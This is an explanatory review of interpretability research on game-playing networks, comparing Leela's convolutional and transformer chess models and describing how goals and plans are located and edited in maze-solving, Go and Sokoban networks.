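A convolution applies the same nine matrices at every square. This suits Go, where the rules are the same across the board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) points out that chess is a worse fit, because a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting rank and castling differs between kingside and queenside.

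A convolutional network can infer a square's position from its distance to the edges. If one input map is all ones, the zero padding around the board marks the edge, and later layers can pass this information inwards. Leela's inputs include constant maps for this purpose, and the two leftover constants in T82's input come from them.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studies Leela Zero, an open-source copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero had one input map that was all ones when Black was to move and all zeros when White was. The network could detect the edge of the board from this map only when playing Black, which gave Black a slight advantage. Leela Zero's developers added a second map to correct this.

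A transformer also applies the same matrices at every square, but T82's positional code identifies each square from the start, and smolgen's biases can give each square its own connections. So the network can learn to treat h4 differently from d4 without first computing where the edges are. Monroe and colleagues argue that tokens can specialise in their own squares and that this makes better use of the parameters.

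### Reading a map as a picture

Single maps in a convolutional network are sometimes easy to read. Du found maps throughout Leela Zero that show each player's stones. Another, map 166, looks much like the final policy, with high values at the points where the network is likely to play.

Du attributes this to the residual connections, which carry each map forward under the same index from block to block. The ReLU at the end of each block probably contributes too. It sets each negative value to zero separately, which may distort a fact spread over many maps but can leave a fact with its own map unchanged. Leela's convolutional chess networks also have residual connections and a ReLU at the end of each block.

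T82's residual stream has no such function, only normalisation, which rescales each vector as a whole. Training is therefore less likely to store a fact in a single entry, so researchers usually have to find the right direction with a probe or a dictionary of features. They can then draw a picture from a transformer too, because a feature in BT4 has one activation for each square.

Convolutional networks can also be hard to interpret. Du traced how one important map in Leela Zero forms and found 154 contributing combinations of map and layer, which together accounted for only about 40% of the map's effect.

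### What the output requires

Jenner and colleagues looked for information about future moves at the squares those moves involve because T82's policy head scores each move using its source and target squares. A network with a different policy head could store that information elsewhere.

AlphaZero's policy consists of 73 maps, and each cell of a map stands for the square a move starts from. Fifty-six maps cover queen-like moves by direction and distance, eight cover knight moves, and nine cover promotions to pieces other than a queen. In the example puzzle, the knight move's score is in the f4 cell of one map, and the score for a rook move from d4 to h4 is in the d4 cell of another. Leela's later convolutional networks use the same 73 maps and compute them with two more convolutions.

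If those two convolutions have 3 × 3 kernels like the rest, a move's score can draw only on squares within two steps of its source. That range includes g6 for the knight's move but not h4 for the rook's, so information about a long move has to reach its source square before the policy head. This head should therefore depend more on source squares than the one in T82, where patching had its main effects at target squares.

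Leela's older policy head joined all the maps into one list and used a dense layer to compute scores for 1,858 moves. This layer has a separate weight for every combination of map, square and move, so it could use information about h4 just as well if that information were stored at a1. The choice of output format seems to matter little for strength. When Silver and colleagues replaced the 73 maps with a flat list of moves, the final result was almost the same, although training was slightly slower.

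Leela Zero has a dense policy layer of this kind, but Du found that its information was still mostly aligned with the board's squares. The policy head reduces the network's output to two maps. The dense layer computes a move's score from the matching point in one map and the point one row lower in the other. This shift leaves the second map's top row free for scoring a pass, which has no point on the board.

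When the dense layer computes the score for passing, it also gives some weight to the third row from the bottom. Du therefore predicted that Leela Zero would be more likely to pass on a board with its best moves on that row. The probability of passing was two to three times higher than on rotated copies of the same board, which are equivalent under the rules of Go. A convolutional network can thus store information at the wrong square, as BT4 may do at a3, b2 and b4. Patching only the matching point would miss some of that information.

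### Leela's change of design

The developers compared the policies of their transformers with that of T78, their strongest convolutional network.

| Network | Date | Design | Parameters | Operations per position | Elo relative to T78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | December 2021 | Convolutional | 194.5 million | 12.5 billion | 0 |
| BT1 | August 2022 | Transformer | 92 million | 5.6 billion | +13 |
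| BT2 | March 2023 | Transformer | 82 million | 4.0 billion | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | Transformer | 105.5 million | 4.2 billion | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | Transformer | 191.3 million | 7.6 billion | +270 |

BT1, which did not yet have smolgen, matched T78 with less than half the parameters and computation. Later gains came with smolgen, more heads, a better input layer and, in BT4, a larger network. BT4's advantage therefore comes from several improvements as well as the change from convolution to attention.

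Monroe and colleagues compared the two designs at nearly equal size. Their convolutional network, Leela-CNN, has 512 maps, a depth of 40, and squeeze-and-excitation. In the "one move ahead" rows, a program tries each legal move and uses the network's value to choose.

| | Leela-CNN | Leela-CF (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 195 million | 191 million |
| Operations per run | 12.5 billion | 7.6 billion |
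| Elo, policy only | 2096 | 2374 |
| Puzzles solved, policy only | 82.1% | 93.5% |
| Elo, one move ahead | 2168 | 2466 |
| Puzzles solved, one move ahead | 92.5% | 97.2% |

Given the gap of 278 Elo points, the transformer is expected to score about 83% against the convolutional network. It also solves slightly more puzzles in a single run than Leela-CNN does when a program tries every move for it, which takes about 33 times as much computation. With full search, the transformer's lead shrinks to between 105 and 112 Elo points.

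Leela-CNN and Leela-CF match in size, but the researchers did not train them together on the same data. Leela-CNN was an existing network that the project had used in tournaments. The researchers found that transformers were about equally strong whether they trained on games played by convolutional networks or by other transformers, so the kind of network that produced the games probably explains little of the gap. The sizes of Leela-CNN and Leela-CF also match those of T78 and BT4 almost exactly, so the two tables may largely describe the same comparison.

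### The missing experiment

These results do not show whether a convolutional Leela represents future moves by square. As with T82, strong play could come from heuristics alone. If Leela-CNN does look ahead, it could store the later moves at their target squares, at their source squares or somewhere else.

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for human chess concepts, not for the squares of later moves. Du's work on Leela Zero is closer to this question because it concerns ladders in Go, where judging the first move correctly depends on what happens many moves later. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones and the defender has one forced reply each time, so the stones zigzag across the board. The attacker wins at the edge unless one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, is already in the path.

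Du made 50 pairs of boards, each pair having one board with a ladder breaker and one without. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then ran the network on the boards without a breaker, but replaced map 118 in the first five blocks with map 118 from the boards with a breaker. This produced 79.9% of the difference in log probability, compared with 15.7% for the next most important map. The information also appeared in map 118 about as early as possible. In one example, it took at least four blocks to travel from the breaker to the ladder move, and map 118 clearly differed between the two boards by then.

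However, map 118 looked nearly the same after Du removed the ladder by moving one stone. The map seems to register a stone in a certain direction, which is a fact about the present board, and other parts of the network must detect the ladder. Du also replaced the map at all 361 points at once, so the experiment cannot show whether the map's value at the point where any particular later move would be played matters.

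*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) tests for look-ahead in another transformer outside Leela, an image generator trained to draw its move on a picture of a chessboard. Probes on its activations predicted the squares of the opponent's reply and the player's next move better than probes that received a description of the board and the correct first move. The predictions were best halfway through the network. Probes alone cannot show that the generator uses this information to choose its move.

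Experiments on mazes and the puzzle game Sokoban have tested whether convolutional networks store plans by location, but those networks do not play chess. Among Leela's own networks, T80 may be the best candidate for such a test. Its training run started in April 2022. T80 has a convolutional body of 15 blocks with 512 maps, but its policy head uses attention, like T82's. If patching the third move's target square had the same effect in T80 as in T82, square-aligned look-ahead would not depend on attention between squares in the body of the network. If it had no such effect, the policy head would be an unlikely explanation for the difference, because both networks use the same type.

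## Moving goals and plans on convolutional maps

Convolutional networks that play simpler games than chess allow the kind of edit still missing for Leela. In a maze-solving network, changing one number can change where the agent heads. In networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, edits at a few squares change the route the agent or a box will take. Researchers have also partly traced how the weights of these networks build such routes.

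### A goal stored on eleven maps

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that guides an agent through a maze to a piece of cheese. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It takes in a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for stepping in each of four directions and for staying put. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent for reaching the cheese and making rewarded behaviour more likely.

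During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The agent therefore has at least two competing goals, and it tends to go to the cheese when the cheese is close.

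About halfway through, the network has 128 maps of 16 × 16 values, or 32,768 numbers in all. Mini and colleagues inspected these maps and found 11 channels, including channel 55, with high values that follow the cheese as it moves around the maze.

To check that the channels carry the cheese's location, the researchers used activation patching to replace all eleven maps with those from another maze. They then measured how often this changed the network's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The action changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. Even a perfect swap would not change the action every time, because the same step can lead towards both cheese locations. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little other information about the maze.

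### Changing one number

The researchers then wrote a false cheese location into channel 55 by hand:

1. They chose a target square in the maze and found the matching cell of the map. The maze has a 25 × 25 grid, so each cell covers about 1.6 squares in each direction.
2. They ran the network on the current picture as far as the layer with the 128 maps.
3. They set the chosen cell of channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 values as they were.
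4. They let the remaining layers run and used the resulting probabilities for the agent's next step.
5. They repeated the edit at every step.

With this edit, the agent often walks to the chosen area and ignores the real cheese. To measure how well the edit works, Mini and colleagues used the normalised path probability. These mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start to any square. If the path has n steps, and the network gives the correct action at step i a probability of pᵢ, then

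normalised path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path. Without the nth root, distant squares would always score worse, because each extra step multiplies the total by another number below 1.

The researchers removed the cheese and aimed the edit at each open square in turn. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each. Putting real cheese on the target square, with no edit, worked better than either edit.

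If every step had the same probability, raising it from 0.647 to 0.695 would double the agent's chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, from 1.3% to 2.6%. The agent arrives more often than this, since it can take a wrong step and turn back. The score can also hide a serious failure. If nine steps have a probability of 99% and the tenth, at a fork, has only 5%, the score is still 0.73, although the agent will usually take the wrong branch.

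Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find, because real cheese gave a better result than the edit. This is likely, since real cheese changes the picture and can affect all 128 maps. But the form of the edit may explain part of the difference. Real cheese produces a natural pattern on each map, whereas the edit writes a single number at a strength the researchers had tuned. The eleven channels might therefore control the agent better than the 0.695 result indicates.

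The agent's other goal also limits the edit. The score falls as the target gets further from the path to the top-right corner, and some squares are very hard to make the agent visit.

This edit uses one channel to change the location of a goal, not a planned move. The cheese's location is a fact about the present maze, much like the pawn on g2 in the BT4 experiment, and the later layers still have to compute which way to go. They might plan a whole route or choose each step by a simpler rule, and the edit would work in either case.

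Mini and colleagues also removed the goal by subtracting a direction that covers the whole layer. To find it, they ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese and took the difference between the two sets of 128 maps. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes the agent behaved as if the cheese were hidden. The direction worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original location, so it mostly encodes cheese at a particular place. Adding it did not make the agent seek the cheese more strongly.

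### Ladders in Go

The edit to map 118 of Leela Zero, the Go network, also concerned a fact about the current position, a stone in the path of a ladder. It changed 1,805 numbers in one channel but did not move a goal or change a planned move.

Map 118 is used only for ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. According to *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, each of the other three diagonal directions seems to have a similar map. The rules of Go are the same in every direction, but a convolution does not build in this symmetry, so the network has to learn each direction separately. The network also judges ladders much less accurately when they start shorter or longer than those in the experiment. The researcher suggests that long ladders were rare in training because players seldom play them out. A network that followed the ladder stone by stone should depend less on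 which lengths it had seen in training.

### Reading planned moves in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes around a small grid of walls and open floor until every box is on a target. It can push a box but not pull it, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. The game is a common test of planning because one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a DRC network, a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three convolutional layers, each with 32 maps that match the 8 × 8 board. The network is recurrent, so it keeps its maps from one step of the game to the next and updates them. Before each action, it runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Training rewarded the agent for solving levels but gave it no model of the game's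 rules and no search procedure.

The researchers gave every square two labels that depend on what the agent will do later in the level. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. A label is "never" if the event it describes will not happen again. Together, the labels for all 64 squares describe a route for the agent and for each box.

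Linear probes were trained to predict these labels from the network's maps. For each square, the main probe received only the 32 numbers at that location in one layer. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself. Adding the eight neighbouring locations barely helped them, although it helped the probes on the board considerably. The information about a square's future is therefore mostly at that square. This is clearer evidence of where the information is than the two-square probe on Leela gives.

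### Changing the route

A linear probe has one vector of 32 numbers for each label. To edit the plan, Bush and colleagues added that vector to the maps at the chosen square:

g_new(x, y) = g(x, y) + w

Here g(x, y) is the list of 32 values at the square, and w is the probe's vector for a label such as "down" or "never". The edit uses a learned direction across all 32 channels to change a planned move.

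The researchers tested it on levels they had designed with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. The routes were for the agent in one set of levels and for a box in the other. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates on 200 levels of each kind, with random vectors of similar length for comparison.

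| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeed surprisingly often, and their results vary widely. For the agent's route, the standard deviation between sets of random vectors is more than 30 percentage points in every layer. Evidently, disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The box edits in the third layer are the most convincing, because random vectors almost never work there.

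In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes also detect changes to the planned route at squares the researchers did not edit, and the network fills in the rest of the long route itself. This is what we would expect if the network uses these labels to build a plan. The new labels at the edited squares are weaker evidence, because the researchers added the probe's own vector there, so the probe would detect those labels even if the network ignored the edit.

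Jenner's team could not obtain this kind of result when they tried to steer Leela with their probe. The task here is easier, though, because each level offers only two sensible routes, the edits cover several squares, and the researchers reapply them at every step of the game, whereas an edit to Leela has only one pass to take effect.

A network may be able to store plans this way without recurrence. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a residual convolutional network, which has no memory between steps. Leela's convolutional networks are broadly of this type.

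### A harder test of the probes

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC network and tested similar edits on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box directions finds at least 90% of box moves as early as 50 steps ahead.

Instead of adding the whole probe vector, they made the smallest change that would raise the probe's score for a direction to a set level:

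h_new = h + max(0, α − h · p) · p / ‖p‖²

Here h is the list of values at a square, p is the probe's vector for the direction, and α is the target score. If the score is already that high, nothing changes. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

Edits to a box's direction changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many failures occurred when the new direction would have left the box stuck, for example against a wall it would later have to leave. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious dead end, which raised the figure to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own direction succeeded in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous measure.

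The network's resistance to bad pushes suggests that it draws on more than the edited label. The researchers edited only the current square of the box or the agent, so the rest of the maps still held the old plan. When they stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan. The results are therefore mostly about control over the next push or step. Bush and colleagues' edits to squares further along a route bear more directly on whether a later move influences the present one.

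### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the probes are unnecessary in this network because single channels, which they call "path channels", already hold the plan in readable form. In a channel for pushes to the right, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will be pushed right.

The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by hand. Twenty represent the directions of box moves, ten represent the directions of the agent's moves, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. The other 37 include channels for the next action or the locations of the targets, and 21 that the researchers could not interpret.

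Some channels cover the next ten or so steps and others cover later steps, so the network can store two different plans for the same square. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over. The value then moves to a short-term channel.

Many of the maps are shifted by a square or two from the board, so the researchers had to correct for the shift before reading them. In a shifted map, an edit at the location that exactly matches a square would miss the activation for that square, even though the plan is still laid out like the board.

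To test what the path channels do, the researchers erased their stored values at each step but let the network recompute them from the current picture. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

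The researchers also changed the values in these channels to make the agent take a different action. The table compares the results with the more generous scores for the probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for box moves | 86.3% |
| Channels for the agent's moves | 53.2% |
| Both groups of channels | 88.1% |
| Channels for the next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
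| Channels for the next action, across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Probe vector for box moves | 82.5% |
| Probe vector for the agent's moves | 20.7% |

The two highest scores come from editing channels that hold the action the network has already chosen, so they do not show control over a plan. Editing those channels is more like changing a move's score in Leela's last layer. For planned box moves, the channels do only slightly better than the probe, and the margins of error overlap. The improvement is much clearer for the agent's moves. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probe does worse because it also draws on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The score of 53.2% is still low, partly because the agent's channels affect its action only when it is not pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was.

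These edits are more complicated than changing one number in channel 55 of the maze network, because each direction has several channels. But they change planned moves, which the channel 55 edit does not.

### Extending a plan square by square

Because the plan is in single channels, the researchers could read from the weights how the network builds it. The first layers of the network put small positive values in the path channels next to boxes and targets. The convolutions then extend these into routes. In simplified form, if r(x) is the value for a rightward push at column x of some row, one step computes

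r_new(x) = a · r(x) + b · r(x − 1) + c · r(x + 1) + other terms

The term with b extends the plan forwards. If a box will be pushed right from column x − 1, it will land on column x, where the agent can push it right again. The term with c extends the plan backwards from a target. If a box must be pushed right from column x + 1, the agent can get it there by pushing it right from column x. Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights "plan-extension kernels", and note that they contain the part of the game's rules that determines where a box ends up after each push.

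Other kernels copy values from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a planned route turn. They are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so the route tends to continue straight until something blocks it. At walls and targets, the network adds negative values that stop the route from extending further.

Negative values also travel along a route. In one large level, the plan growing backwards from the target went straight on at a fork and ended at a wall. The wall's negative value then spread back along the dead end and weakened it, so the other branch could grow and reach the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

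They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which a planned move had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive preserved the planned move in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes earlier work that led to the Sokoban research. The simpler network in that work solves mazes by a related method, marking dead ends as negative until only the correct path remains.

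Since a 3 × 3 convolution moves information only one square, longer routes should take longer to plan. Bush and colleagues found this in their own agent. They built levels in which pushing the nearest box onto its target blocks a corridor that the agent still needs. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but three extra steps of standing still before its first move when it was 14 squares long.

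The kernels also explain why the network, which had trained only on small levels, failed on large ones. Values fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that update the maps by 1.2 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level that it had failed before. Four other separately trained networks of the same design had similar channels and kernels.

### Choosing between routes

Bush and colleagues argue that their agent evaluates its plans. In some examples, it first plans to push two boxes to the same target, then redirects one of them. In others, it drops a short route that would block its way. The agent found another route when they added a wall across its planned one, but it sometimes kept its old plan when they removed a wall to open a shortcut. These selected examples show that plans change, but not how the network chooses between them.

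Taufeeque and colleagues were more doubtful in 2024. They found no representation of a plan's value and no sign that the network holds several plans at once and compares them. The extra thinking time a level required did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded with low confidence that the network does not search.

In later work, the researchers found a mechanism for choosing between routes. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, so the strongest direction wins. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both appeared at first, then the slightly stronger one eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the two directions' channels, both routes remained.

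In the Sokoban network, one route suppresses the other inside the maps, before the network chooses an action. This is better evidence of competition between plans than exists for Leela, where the softmax could explain why one line affects another.

However, the network does not seem to choose between competing routes by comparing their results. Each step carries a small penalty, so the agent should prefer the shorter route. But when researchers started the network with partly completed routes of 13 and 7 squares, each missing two squares, it chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network therefore favours the route that connects first or most strongly. In normal play this is usually the shorter one, because a short route takes fewer convolutions to complete.

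Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the values in the path channels as a rough measure of how good each push is, since targets strengthen a route and dead ends weaken it. The network can thus reject a route that does not work, but between two workable routes it appears to take whichever develops first. Much of its behaviour remains unexplained, including what makes it switch from one box to another. Because Sokoban has no opponent, these experiments cannot show how a convolutional network would represent an opponent's reply.
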